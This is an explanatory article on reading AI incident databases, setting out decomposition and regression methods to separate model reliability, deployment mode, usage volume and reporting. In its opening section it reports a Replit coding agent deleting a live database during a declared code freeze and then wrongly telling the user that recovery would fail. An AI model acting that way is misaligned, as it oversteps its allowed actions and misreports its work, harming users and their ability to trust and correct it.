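# Separating changes in model reliability from changes in deployment mode in AI incident trends

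## Why rising AI incident severity can have several causes

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use contributed to harm. Public incident databases have grown quickly since 2022, and some recent entries describe erased company databases and cloud outages, which a chatbot that only produces text cannot cause by itself. Models may be failing more often than they used to, but the entries could look the same if models had stayed as they were, or improved, while companies connected them to more systems that can break. It matters which explanation is correct because the remedies differ.

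Two well-documented failures show why these causes are hard to separate. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how the chatbot declared its love for him, insisted that he was unhappily married and kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it. Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards. He also pointed out that he could have closed the browser window, and that the chatbot could talk about hacking computers but had no means of doing it.

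In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to working systems. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin found out only after the deletion was complete. The agent then incorrectly told him that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it by hand.

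In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the Bing case of February 2023 with the Replit case of July 2025. They attribute the difference to deployment rather than a worse model, arguing that the systems differed in how much they could do on their own and therefore in what the user could still stop. That is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it, because the model, the task and the permissions all changed between them. Separating these causes would require running the Replit agent's model in a plain chat window and giving the 2023 Bing model the password to a database. With that access, the Bing model might well have done more damage than the Replit agent did.

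The Replit episode contains a smaller comparison in which the system stays the same. The agent made at least two errors, the deletion and the false statement about recovery. The deletion took effect immediately, but the false statement could do lasting damage only if Lemkin kept believing it, and he tried the recovery anyway. Because the two errors are of different kinds, the comparison only illustrates how a person can stop an error that has to pass through them before it does lasting damage.

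Both companies looked to product changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change the code. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the company might experiment with shorter conversations. These responses fit the deployment explanation but do not prove it, because companies under pressure make the quickest fixes first, and product settings can be changed faster than models.

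### The terms

*Deployment mode* is how much a system does between points of human involvement. In *advisory mode*, the system produces an output and a person decides whether to act on it. For example, a chatbot suggests a flight, and the traveller checks the date and decides whether to buy the ticket. In *acting mode*, the system itself changes files, accounts, money or physical things, as when an agent buys the ticket with the traveller's stored card. Deployment mode depends on the product and its user as well as the model, so the same model can work in either mode.

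If the traveller pays for a flight in the wrong month, that is an *incident*. If the traveller spots the wrong date before paying, that is a near miss. The *severity* of an incident is the amount of harm it does, here the price of a useless ticket. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of flights that people ask the system to find. *Reliability* is how rarely the model fails per unit of exposure when the deployment mode and the kind of task stay fixed. A model that gets one date wrong in a thousand simple return trips is more reliable than one that gets ten wrong. We would learn very little about either model by comparing one's error rate on simple return trips with the other's on round-the-world itineraries.

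Suppose a model picks the wrong date in one of every hundred bookings, and travellers who read its suggestions catch nine of every ten mistakes. Out of a thousand bookings, one traveller ends up with a useless ticket in advisory mode and ten do in acting mode, where nobody checks, even though the model is equally reliable in both.

Before 2023, the incident databases already included AI systems that take actions. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that autonomous vehicles were among the systems that appeared most often in that period. More recently, language models, which mostly gave answers in 2023, have also begun to run commands and spend money.

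### Four explanations and what each would mean for policy

A rising trend in recorded harm has four candidate explanations, and several can hold at once.

Models may have become less reliable. The flight assistant would then get more dates wrong on the same trips in the same mode, and it would mainly be up to developers to fix this by testing models harder before release and withdrawing versions that fail. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* provides weak evidence against this explanation. It shows that the proportion of reported incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. The evidence is weak because that proportion would also fall if other kinds of incident increased. Booth, drawing on an AI tool that sorts the reports, found that reports of malicious use of AI, above all for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since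 2022. The number of capability failures could therefore have risen throughout that period even as their share fell.

Severity may also rise because more deployments are in acting mode. Harm per task then increases even if errors are no more common, because nobody checks the model's output before it takes effect. If so, policy would focus on permissions, backups, approval steps and the separation of test data from live data, and much of the duty would fall on the companies that build and configure products. Stopping the release of one model would help less, because its successor would be given the same permissions. Wang and colleagues studied 695 agent incidents and found that approval steps would miss some of the failures.

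Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, noted a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents among the entries added from February to April 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a coding agent that reportedly deleted an online course provider's infrastructure and its snapshots, and another that reportedly erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache. But only 7 of the 109 new entries were agent and workflow failures, compared with 22 for scams that used synthetic media. Agents account for little of the growth in the number of entries, whatever their effect on severity.

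Changes in deployment also depend partly on reliability, so better models can lead to worse incidents by making riskier deployments attractive. People now give coding agents access to live databases because the models have become good enough to be worth the risk. Hardly anyone would have given that access to the Bing chatbot of 2023.

The third possibility is more use. If each task is as safe as before but people run ten times as many, total harm rises about tenfold while the average severity of an incident stays the same. The worst incident on record will still tend to get worse, because rarer disasters become likely to occur as the number of tasks grows. A record-setting failure can therefore happen even if neither the models nor their deployment modes have changed. Growth in use calls for more incident responders, insurance, and compensation for victims. It is not evidence that AI has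 become more dangerous per task, although a legislature may reasonably demand a lower failure rate if total harm becomes large enough.

Finally, reporting may have become more complete, so that the databases capture more of the harm even if the total hasn't changed. Atherton told Booth that increased media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise. Legal duties to report can also add incidents, especially severe ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes these duties. The EU's AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident" and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to authorities,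 but those that become public will mostly concern grave events, and they could raise the average severity in the databases without any change in what AI systems do. If better reporting explains the trend, a rising count is partly good news, and a government that punished the companies with the most reports would encourage them to report less.

Analysts can calculate how much of a change in harm comes from model reliability, deployment mode and volume only if the records provide the right counts.

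### The public records

Four public records are the usual starting points. Their compilers work in different ways and do not count quite the same thing.

| Record | Who compiles it | Raw material | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, with public submissions | Mostly news reports, with one entry per event | Incident numbers up to 1828 (mid-November 2026) |
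| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | News articles only | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (early December 2026) |
| AIAAIC Repository | The AIAAIC team, with public submissions | Media reports | 2,249 records (17 June 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Simon Mylius and colleagues at MIT | Reports from the AI Incident Database | No incidents of its own |

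The AI Incident Database covers "harms or near harms", and its editors merge all the reports about one event into one entry, whatever the scale of the event. The count rises by one for Incident 1824, in which a romance scam ring in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. It also rises by one for Incident 1825, in which a self-driving bus in Japan hit a stone wall and injured nobody.

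The OECD's monitor is far larger because software collects its entries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the category is broad. On 5 December 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a speech in which the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service warned about AI, and an investor's remarks about human extinction. The monitor's total of 19,660 is therefore not a count of harmful events.

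The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also includes events that only might have caused harm. It overlaps little with the AI Incident Database. Wang and colleagues compared the entries with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six incidents in both.

The MIT tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and label each incident by cause, type of harm and severity, among other things. Researchers have yet to validate the labels fully. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers for this purpose.

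Recorded AI incidents have increased on every available measure. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article on Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The pace has since picked up, from 101 new incident numbers in August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) to 148 in May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). Some of those entries concern events from years earlier that editors had only just added, so the figures partly measure editorial work.

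An OECD page from mid-September 2026 lists its monitor's total as about 17,048. The total grew by some 2,600 over the next eleven or twelve weeks, or a little over 30 a day. According to the Stanford figures, the monitor's monthly count was 435 at the start of 2026, or about 14 a day. The pace may really have doubled within a year, but the lower figure may leave out hazards, and the OECD is also reclassifying its older entries, which could shift the total.

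### Why none of them contains a measure of use

An analyst must divide a count of incidents by exposure to get a rate, but none of the four records contains exposure data because their compilers start from events that somebody thought worth publicising. A flight that an agent books correctly produces no news article. The companies that develop and deploy the systems hold the logs that would show how many bookings went well. But Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of trouble are scattered among developers, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications, and that none of them can see everything.

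Publishing total usage would solve only part of the problem. Booth reported that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a deepfake scam circulates on Facebook, journalists can name Facebook but usually not the tool that made the video. Even an analyst with every company's usage figures would not know which company's figures to compare with such an incident.

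The OECD's monitor displays AI incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events, and that percentage has gone down. An OECD conference talk in 2026 reported a stable rate on the same basis, and the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage. This corrects for growth in AI news but not for growth in AI use, which can grow at a different rate. For example, if incidents rise from 100 to 250 while use doubles and AI news triples because of lawsuits, chip exports and elections, incidents fall by 17% as a share of AI news but rise by 25% per task.

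## Splitting a change in harm into reliability, deployment mode and volume

Dividing harm by the number of tasks removes the effect of growing use, but not the effect of a shift from advisory to acting mode. To separate that shift from changes in the models, an analyst can write total harm as a product of several quantities and work out how much each contributed to the change in harm.

### The identity

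Total harm in a period is

H = N × Σₘ (sₘ × fₘ × vₘ)

N is the number of tasks people gave to AI systems. m stands for a deployment mode, here advisory or acting, and Σₘ means that the analyst works out the bracket for each mode and adds the results. sₘ is the share of tasks in mode m, so the shares add up to 1. fₘ is the number of harmful failures per task in that mode, excluding near misses. vₘ is the mean severity of these failures, in whatever unit of harm the analyst has chosen, such as dollars.

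The formula is true by definition, because tasks times failures per task gives failures, and failures times harm per failure gives harm. Since the formula holds whatever caused the harm, it cannot prove any theory about the cause.

Road-safety researchers use the same kind of formula. In *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, a Swedish thesis, Nilsson (2004) wrote the expected number of people injured as exposure × accidents per unit of exposure × people injured per accident, and called the three factors exposure, risk and consequence. Nilsson argued that a count of deaths or accidents normally doesn't show which measures would reduce it most efficiently. A city could cut exposure by getting people to drive less, whereas airbags mainly reduce the consequence of a crash. A single cause can also affect two factors. Faster cars have more accidents and injure people more badly in them.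 Acting mode can similarly raise both the failure rate and the severity of each failure. Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* applies Nilsson's three factors to automated vehicles.

### An invented example

Suppose the number of tasks rises from 100 million to 300 million between two years, and the share done in acting mode rises from 10% to 50%. Failures per million tasks fall from 50 to 40 in advisory mode and from 100 to 80 in acting mode. In both years, an advisory failure does 1 unit of harm and an acting failure does 20. Assume for now that the tasks within each mode stay the same, so the 20% drop in each failure rate is a real gain in reliability.

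| | Advisory, earlier | Advisory, later | Acting, earlier | Acting, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (millions) | 90 | 150 | 10 | 150 |
| Failures per million tasks | 50 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents | 4,500 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Total harm | 4,500 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 240,000 |
| Harm per million tasks | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,600 |

A complete list of incidents would show their number rising from 5,500 to 18,000 and their mean severity from 4.45 to 13.67. Total harm rises tenfold, from 24,500 to 246,000 units. Dividing by the number of tasks accounts for only part of this increase, since harm per million tasks still rises from 245 to 820. All of these figures look like evidence that the models got worse.

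### Kitagawa's decomposition

Demographers faced the same problem earlier with death rates. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating these two effects in "Components of a Difference Between Two Rates". Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) restate her formulas in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* and point out that the method needs only each group's share and rate, not data on individuals. This suits AI incidents, because a company could publish those figures without releasing its users' logs.

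Let r be the harm per task in one mode, which is f × v, and let a prime mark the later year. The mode's contribution to harm per task changes from sr to s′r′. Adding and subtracting s′r splits the change in two:

s′r′ − sr = (s′ − s) × r + s′ × (r′ − r)

The first term is the change in the mode's share, multiplied by the old harm rate. The second is the change in the harm rate, multiplied by the new share. Adding and subtracting sr′ gives a different split that is just as correct:

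s′r′ − sr = (s′ − s) × r′ + s × (r′ − r)

Kitagawa took the average of the two:

s′r′ − sr = (s′ − s) × (r + r′)/2 + (r′ − r) × (s + s′)/2

Adding up the first term over both modes gives the mode effect, and adding up the second gives the within-mode effect.

In the example, advisory mode's share falls by 40 percentage points. Its average harm rate over the two years is 45 per million tasks, so it contributes −0.4 × 45 = −18. Acting mode's share rises by 40 points, and its average harm rate is 1,800 per million tasks, so it contributes 0.4 × 1,800 = +720. The mode effect is the sum of the two, +702.

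For the within-mode effect, the advisory harm rate falls by 10 and the average advisory share is 0.7, which gives −7. The acting harm rate falls by 400 and the average acting share is 0.3, which gives −120. The within-mode effect is therefore −127, and 702 − 127 = 575, exactly the rise from 245 to 820.

The shift to acting mode accounts for more than the whole rise in harm per task, and the better models offset a little of it. A much smaller shift would have cancelled the improvement, since at the later year's failure rates, harm per million tasks returns to 245 at an acting share of about 13%. At the example's 50% share, failure rates would have had to fall by 76% instead of 20% to keep harm per task level.

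An analyst can include volume by applying the same averaging to total harm, which is the number of tasks times harm per task. Multiplying the 200 million extra tasks by the average harm rate of 532.5 units per million gives a volume effect of 106,500 units. Multiplying the rise in the harm rate, 575 units per million tasks, by the average volume of 200 million tasks gives another 115,000 units, made up of a mode effect of +140,400 and a within-mode effect of −25,400. The three effects add up to the actual increase of 221,500 units.

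The within-mode effect can be split further into failure rates and severity. In the example, severity in each mode is constant, so the whole effect comes from failure rates. If the harm per failure in acting mode had instead risen from 20 units to 25, harm per million acting tasks would have stayed at 2,000, and acting mode would have contributed nothing to the within-mode effect. That zero would be the sum of −450 from rarer failures and +450 from more severe ones.

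Changes in composition are usually smaller than in this example. In a draft paper on software for these methods, King and Matthews look at Scotland, where the share of offenders who were reconvicted fell from 32.4% in 2006 to 27.2% in 2016. Meanwhile, people under 30, who are more likely to be reconvicted, fell from 60% to 45% of offenders. Kitagawa's formula attributes 3.9 percentage points of the fall in reconvictions to lower rates within the two age groups and 1.3 points to the ageing of the offender population. A government that took credit for the entire fall would be overclaiming, because a quarter of it came from ageing.

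### How every mode can improve while the average gets worse

If we count failures without considering severity, the rate in the example rises from 55 to 60 per million tasks, even though it falls by a fifth in each deployment mode. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, which the British statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. A trend that holds in every group can disappear or reverse in the combined data.

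The average failure rate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 in the earlier year and 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 in the later year. The average rose even though the rate fell in both modes, because acting mode, which has the higher rate, grew from a 10% share to 50%. Kitagawa's formula gives a mode effect of +18 and a within-mode effect of −13, for a net rise of 5. The average rises only if the shift to acting mode is large enough. If the acting share had risen only to 30%, the average would have fallen to 52, a smaller drop than the fall in either mode's rate.

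Mean severity behaves similarly, except that its weights are shares of incidents rather than tasks. Acting failures rise from 18% of incidents in the earlier year to 67% in the later one, which is enough to triple mean severity even though the harm per failure in each mode stays the same.

The figure of 60 reflects a real increase in the average task's chance of causing harm, and an insurer who covers all of a company's AI use should charge for that. The rates within each mode show whether a company that keeps using AI in the same way should switch to the newer models, and in this example it should. A regulator who saw only the average might block the newer models and leave people using the older ones with the same permissions, which would make things worse.

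### How much the answer depends on the weights

Averaging the two splits, as Kitagawa does, is a choice that affects the result. The mode effect is 780 at the old harm rates and 624 at the new ones.

Each of these figures is right for a particular order of events. Suppose companies first moved to acting mode with the old models, and the models improved afterwards. The move then raises harm per million tasks by 780, and the improvement lowers it by 205, because half of all tasks are already in acting mode. If the models had improved first, when only a tenth of tasks were in acting mode, the improvement would have lowered harm by just 49, and the move would have raised it by 624. The net increase is 575 either way, but the reduction attributed to better models is about four times as large in the first case.

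Using the earlier year's weights for both effects gives 780 − 49 = 731, which is 156 more than the true change. Demographers call this difference an interaction, since it arises only because shares and rates both changed.

*Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, gives a real example of the same problem. The American birth rate fell from 19.435 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988, a drop of 3.536. With 1940 weights, lower birth rates within each age and sex group account for 2.940 of the drop and changes in the age and sex structure account for 0.620. These add up to 3.560, slightly more than the actual drop. With averaged weights, the two parts are 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to exactly 3.536.

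The leftover there was under 1% of the change, so the choice of weights hardly mattered. In the AI example the leftover is 27%, because the acting share grows fivefold between the two dates. Analysts of AI incidents therefore need to choose weights more carefully than demographers usually need to.

Das Gupta quotes Kitagawa's argument for using average weights, that "changes in rates and composition are seldom independent". Since both were changing throughout the period, she thought the period's average conditions were the logical weights. Her premise fits AI, where better models lead people to delegate more.

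Adding volume as a third factor raises the number of orders in which the factors can be changed from two to six. *A general method of decomposing a difference between two rates* (Das Gupta, 1978) extended Kitagawa's approach to several factors. With three factors, the method multiplies the change in one factor by a weighted average of the products of the other two. Products of two values from the same year get a weight of one third each, and products that mix years get one sixth each.

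The volume effect in the example depends on harm per million tasks, which is 245 with old shares and old harm rates, 820 with new shares and new rates, 1,025 with new shares and old rates, and 196 with old shares and new rates. The weighted average of these four figures is 558.5. Multiplying it by the 200 million extra tasks gives a volume effect of 111,700.

Economists divide a change among its factors with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) treats each factor as a player, and a factor's contribution is its average effect over every order in which the factors could change. For a product like the harm identity, this gives the same weights as Das Gupta's method. The paper lists four properties that only this method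 combines: the contributions add up to the total, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never affects the outcome gets zero, and the contributions scale with the outcome.

Mueller, an economist at the University of Zürich, objected that Shapley decompositions and many similar methods lack a sound theoretical basis and assign the leftover in an ad hoc way. That seems right to me as a point about history, because giving every order the same weight treats the factors equally but provides no evidence about the order in which things happened.

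An analyst with monthly figures can shrink the leftover by decomposing each month's change and adding up the results, because the figures change little within a month. With only two dates, Kitagawa's average is exactly right if shares and rates both moved in a straight line between them.

Energy researchers tend to use a different average, the logarithmic mean, in a method called the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI). For each mode, the analyst divides the change in harm by the change in the natural logarithm of harm, then multiplies the result by the logarithm of the ratio of the factor's new value to its old value. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) recommends LMDI based on an earlier comparison of methods. Ang (2015), in *LMDI decomposition approach*, traces this family of methods to studies of industrial electricity consumption in the early 1980s.

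In the example, acting mode's contribution to harm per million tasks rises from 200 to 800, so the logarithmic mean is 600 / ln 4, or about 433. Its share of tasks grew fivefold, so it adds 433 × ln 5, or about 697, to the mode effect. Advisory mode contributes −18, which leaves a mode effect of 678 and a within-mode effect of −103. The method fits a period in which every factor changed by a constant percentage each month, which may describe the spread of a new technology better than a straight line does.

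| Method | Volume effect | Mode effect | Within-mode effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitagawa's average, applied twice | +106,500 | +140,400 | −25,400 |
| Das Gupta or Shapley | +111,700 | +137,800 | −28,000 |
| Logarithmic mean | +103,000 | +139,400 | −20,900 |

All three rows add up to the same increase in total harm, 221,500 units. Each effect has the same direction in all three rows, and the mode effect is close to the same size. The estimates of how much the better models reduced harm differ by about a third, so an analyst should give that figure as a range.

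A mode that did not exist at the earlier date causes problems for every method. Methods that use logarithms fail because the mode's earlier share is zero, which has no logarithm. The usual fix is to take the limit as that share approaches zero, which assigns all the harm from the new mode to the mode effect. Kitagawa's formula has a less visible problem, because it averages the old and new failure rates. If nobody used acting mode in the earlier year, there is no old rate, and the analyst has to assume one. This problem affects language models, which mostly gave answers as recently as 2023.

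Readers can do these calculations with King and Matthews's package for the statistical language R or Li's command for the statistics program Stata. Both use Das Gupta's method.

### The same comparison as a regression

Tables become hard to use when an analyst also adjusts for the month, the product and the type of customer, because many cells then have few incidents or none. Keiding and Clayton describe how a similar interest in comparing rates within groups eventually made regression the dominant approach in their fields.

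For counts of rare events the usual choice is Poisson regression. Nilsson notes that the Poisson distribution, or one closely related to it, approximates accident counts well. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the expected count. For the AI example the model is

log(expected incidents) = log(tasks) + a + b × acting + c × later

The variable "acting" is 1 for acting mode and 0 for advisory mode, and "later" is 1 for the later year and 0 for the earlier one. The term log(tasks) is an exposure offset, which has no coefficient to estimate and turns a model of incident counts into a model of incidents per task.

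The model, fitted to the four cells of the example, gives a baseline of 50 failures per million tasks. Acting mode doubles that rate, and the later year multiplies it by 0.8, which is the 20% improvement. If the analyst leaves out the acting term, the later year appears to multiply the failure rate by 60/55, or 1.09. The improvement then looks like a 9% deterioration, which is Simpson's paradox again, caused by the missing variable.

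Regression also gives a margin of error. With the example's 23,500 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 17% to 23%. If the example had only 235 incidents over the two years, the interval would run from a 43% fall in failures to an 11% rise. The AI Incident Database recorded about that many incidents for 2024 alone. So even an analyst who knew the exact number of tasks in each mode might not be able to distinguish a real 20% improvement from no change in a public record of that size.

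The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because a Poisson model treats incidents as independent. If one faulty update makes an agent delete files for 500 customers, those 500 incidents provide much less information than 500 unrelated ones. Analysts often address this by using a negative binomial model, which allows the variance to exceed the expected count.

A single term for the later year can also mislead when the modes improve at different speeds. Suppose advisory failures fell by 20% as before, but acting failures stayed at 100 per million tasks. The estimated improvement would be about 15% across both modes, even though acting mode would account for 98% of the harm in the later year and would not have improved. The analyst can detect this by adding a term for the combination of acting mode and the later year, so that each mode has its own trend.

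The regression alone does not give the mode effect. Das Gupta insisted that regression and decomposition are different problems, and gave the example of race and poverty in the United States. Race may strongly predict whether a person is poor, while changes in the country's racial composition explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, acting mode could be the best predictor of harm in both years, but the mode effect would still be zero if the acting share had stayed at 10%.

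To get the mode effect, the analyst multiplies the fitted failure rates by the mean severities and puts the results into Kitagawa's formula with the observed shares. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that regression coefficients match Kitagawa's components directly only for a linear model of a yes-or-no outcome in which all the explanatory variables are categorical. A Poisson model with a separate term for every combination of mode and year reproduces the observed rates, so putting its rates into the formula gives the same effects as using the observed rates. A simpler model generally gives an approximation.

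### Why the within-mode effect is not yet reliability

The −127 in the example measures reliability only because the example holds the tasks within each mode constant. In real data, the within-mode effect includes everything that changed within a mode. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender disparities in the UK, uses a regression version of Kitagawa's method and notes that the equivalent quantity, the "unexplained" part of a gap, includes the contribution of unobserved factors.

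The most likely unobserved factor for AI agents is the difficulty of the work. Suppose that in the earlier year a tenth of acting tasks were hard, such as moving a company's database, and the rest were routine. Hard tasks failed 325 times per million and routine ones 75 times, for an average of 100. In the later year half of the tasks are hard, and the failure rates are 130 and 30, for an average of 80. The acting failure rate has fallen by 20%, as in the example, but the failure rate on each kind of task has fallen by 60%. Kitagawa's formula, applied within acting mode, splits the change of −20 into +70 from harder work and −90 from better performance. If more than 70% of the later tasks had been hard, the acting failure rate would have risen despite the improvement on both kinds of task.

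The stakes can change too. An agent that deletes a folder does far more harm if the folder holds a hospital's records than if it holds test files. When companies give agents access to more valuable systems, severity within acting mode rises, even if the agents make the same mistakes as often as before.

Human checks and technical safeguards also affect the result, because the failure rate in the identity counts only failures that cause harm. That rate equals the model's error rate multiplied by the chance that no person or safeguard stops the error in time. If travellers who used to catch nine wrong dates in ten become complacent and catch only eight, the number of useless tickets doubles with no change in the model. Conversely, Replit's separation of development databases from live ones could reduce incidents in acting mode even if the next model made just as many mistakes.

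These influences can push the within-mode effect either way, so its sign alone does not show whether models improved. Harder tasks and higher stakes hide gains in reliability, while backups and better permissions can be mistaken for such gains. Das Gupta warned that the effects in a decomposition need not be causes and that hidden forces may lie behind them. This warning also applies to the mode effect. If companies moved to acting mode because the models had become more reliable, then some of the +702 resulted from better models.

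## Choosing a denominator and finding counts of agent actions

The harm identity measures usage in tasks. An analyst could instead divide incidents by users, conversations, hours or *tool calls*. A tool call is a model's request to use outside software, such as running a command or sending a message. Different units can lead to opposite conclusions about the same systems. Companies publish few counts of any of them.

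### What each unit can answer

| Unit | What the rate shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How likely a typical user is to suffer an incident in a year | It rises when people use AI more, even if each use is equally safe |
| Conversations | How often a chat leads to harm | A one-line question counts as much as an afternoon of advice |
| Tasks | How often a delegated job leads to harm | Tasks may get longer or harder |
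| Tool calls | How often a single step causes harm | Harmless calls dilute the rate |
| Irreversible actions | How often a step that nobody can undo causes harm | Someone has to judge what is irreversible |
| Running time | How much harm to expect from an hour of agent work | Faster models do more in an hour |

The right denominator depends on who will use the rate. A traveller deciding whether to let an agent book flights wants to know what share of bookings go wrong. An insurer that covers a travel company for a year cares more about incidents per customer, because a customer who books twice as often poses about twice the risk. A company that leaves agents running overnight may want incidents per hour, to decide how many engineers to keep on call.

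Tasks are usually the best denominator to start with when judging whether models have become more reliable, since people want a result and rarely care how many steps it took. Developers can count tool calls more easily, but the number of calls per task depends on how a model works. An agent that checks the calendar ten times before booking a flight will have fewer errors per call than one that checks once, even if both buy the wrong ticket equally often.

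Counting only irreversible actions, such as paying for the ticket, removes most of this padding. But whether an action is irreversible often depends on the customer's systems. For example, deleting a database is disastrous only if the customer has no recent backup.

### Santoro's clinical example

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that only self-driving cars largely escape the denominator problem. Regulators can divide crashes by miles driven, and companies have to report both. For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of synthetic files, of people who see them, or of settings in which they could do harm, and nobody keeps a register of any of these.

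A widely quoted figure about hiring software is a poor denominator for discrimination incidents. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That figure counts employers, but discrimination can occur in each hiring decision that AI shapes. Employers do not have to disclose those decisions, and software vendors do not report them.

Santoro's main example is healthcare, where he considers three denominators. The narrowest unit is a single model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor sees it. The next is an AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is a patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way.

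Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient encounters in a month. In each encounter, its AI systems produce 200 outputs and clinicians respond to five of them. Ten patients come to harm over the month. The hospital can report a harm rate of 1% per encounter, 0.2% per decision or 0.005% per output. If the vendor then adds a background score that doubles the number of outputs, the rate per output halves, although the number of patients harmed stays the same.

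Santoro thinks each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output directs attention to the model and its developer, a rate per decision to how clinicians use the model's advice, and a rate per encounter to the hospital that installed it. The decision seems the most useful denominator because that is where the system can affect a patient's care. Hospitals could count these decisions if their electronic records flagged them, but most currently do not. Santoro adds that even a perfect count would not show that AI caused the harm, since patients also come to harm without it. Showing causation would require a comparison with unassisted care.

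### How the unit can decide the verdict

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each action. Its chance of getting through *n* actions without one is 0.999 to the power *n*. A flight booking that takes ten actions would therefore go wrong 1% of the time, and a database migration that takes 500 actions would go wrong 39% of the time. If a company switched its agents from bookings to migrations, its failure rate per task would rise about fortyfold with the same model.

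Now suppose the company also adopts a better model, with a 0.02% chance of a mistake per action. The migrations then go wrong 9.5% of the time. Compared with the old model on bookings, the new one makes a fifth as many mistakes per action, but its tasks go wrong almost ten times as often. To bring the migrations down to the old 1%, the chance of a mistake per action would have to fall fiftyfold from the old model's 0.1%, to 0.002%.

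A fair test of reliability would compare both models on bookings, where the new model would fail 0.2% of the time and the old one 1%. Longer tasks hide that improvement if we measure only failures per task, and harder tasks can too.

The remedy is to write failures per task as actions per task times failures per action. The old model averages 0.01 failures per booking, and the new one averages 0.1 per migration. Kitagawa's averaging splits the increase of 0.09 into +0.294 from longer tasks and −0.204 from the new model's lower failure rate per action. The only extra data needed is the average number of actions per task in each period, which any company that logs its agents' tool calls by task could calculate.

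### Whether the risk per action is constant

The 39% figure depends on the assumptions that every action is equally risky and that a mistake in one action doesn't change the risk of the next. Neither is obviously true. An agent may be more likely to make mistakes early, while working out what the user wants, or late, after losing track of what it has done.

The best-known evidence comes from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks with known human completion times. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need explained METR's results fairly well. If the chance is constant, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord measures task length in human working time, so the analysis supports a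 constant risk per action only if agents take roughly the same number of actions for each human minute.

If the risk is constant, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should also be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's data, the two lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% lengths are generally four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, so agents do worse on short tasks than their half-lives would imply if the risk were constant.

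In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a newer analysis in which the risk of failure falls during a task. The analysis uses a shape parameter, *k*, which is 1 when the risk is constant and below 1 when it falls. *k* is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. If the ten-action booking still fails 1% of the time, a *k* of 0.6 implies that a task 50 times as long fails about 10% of the time, compared with 39% under constant risk.

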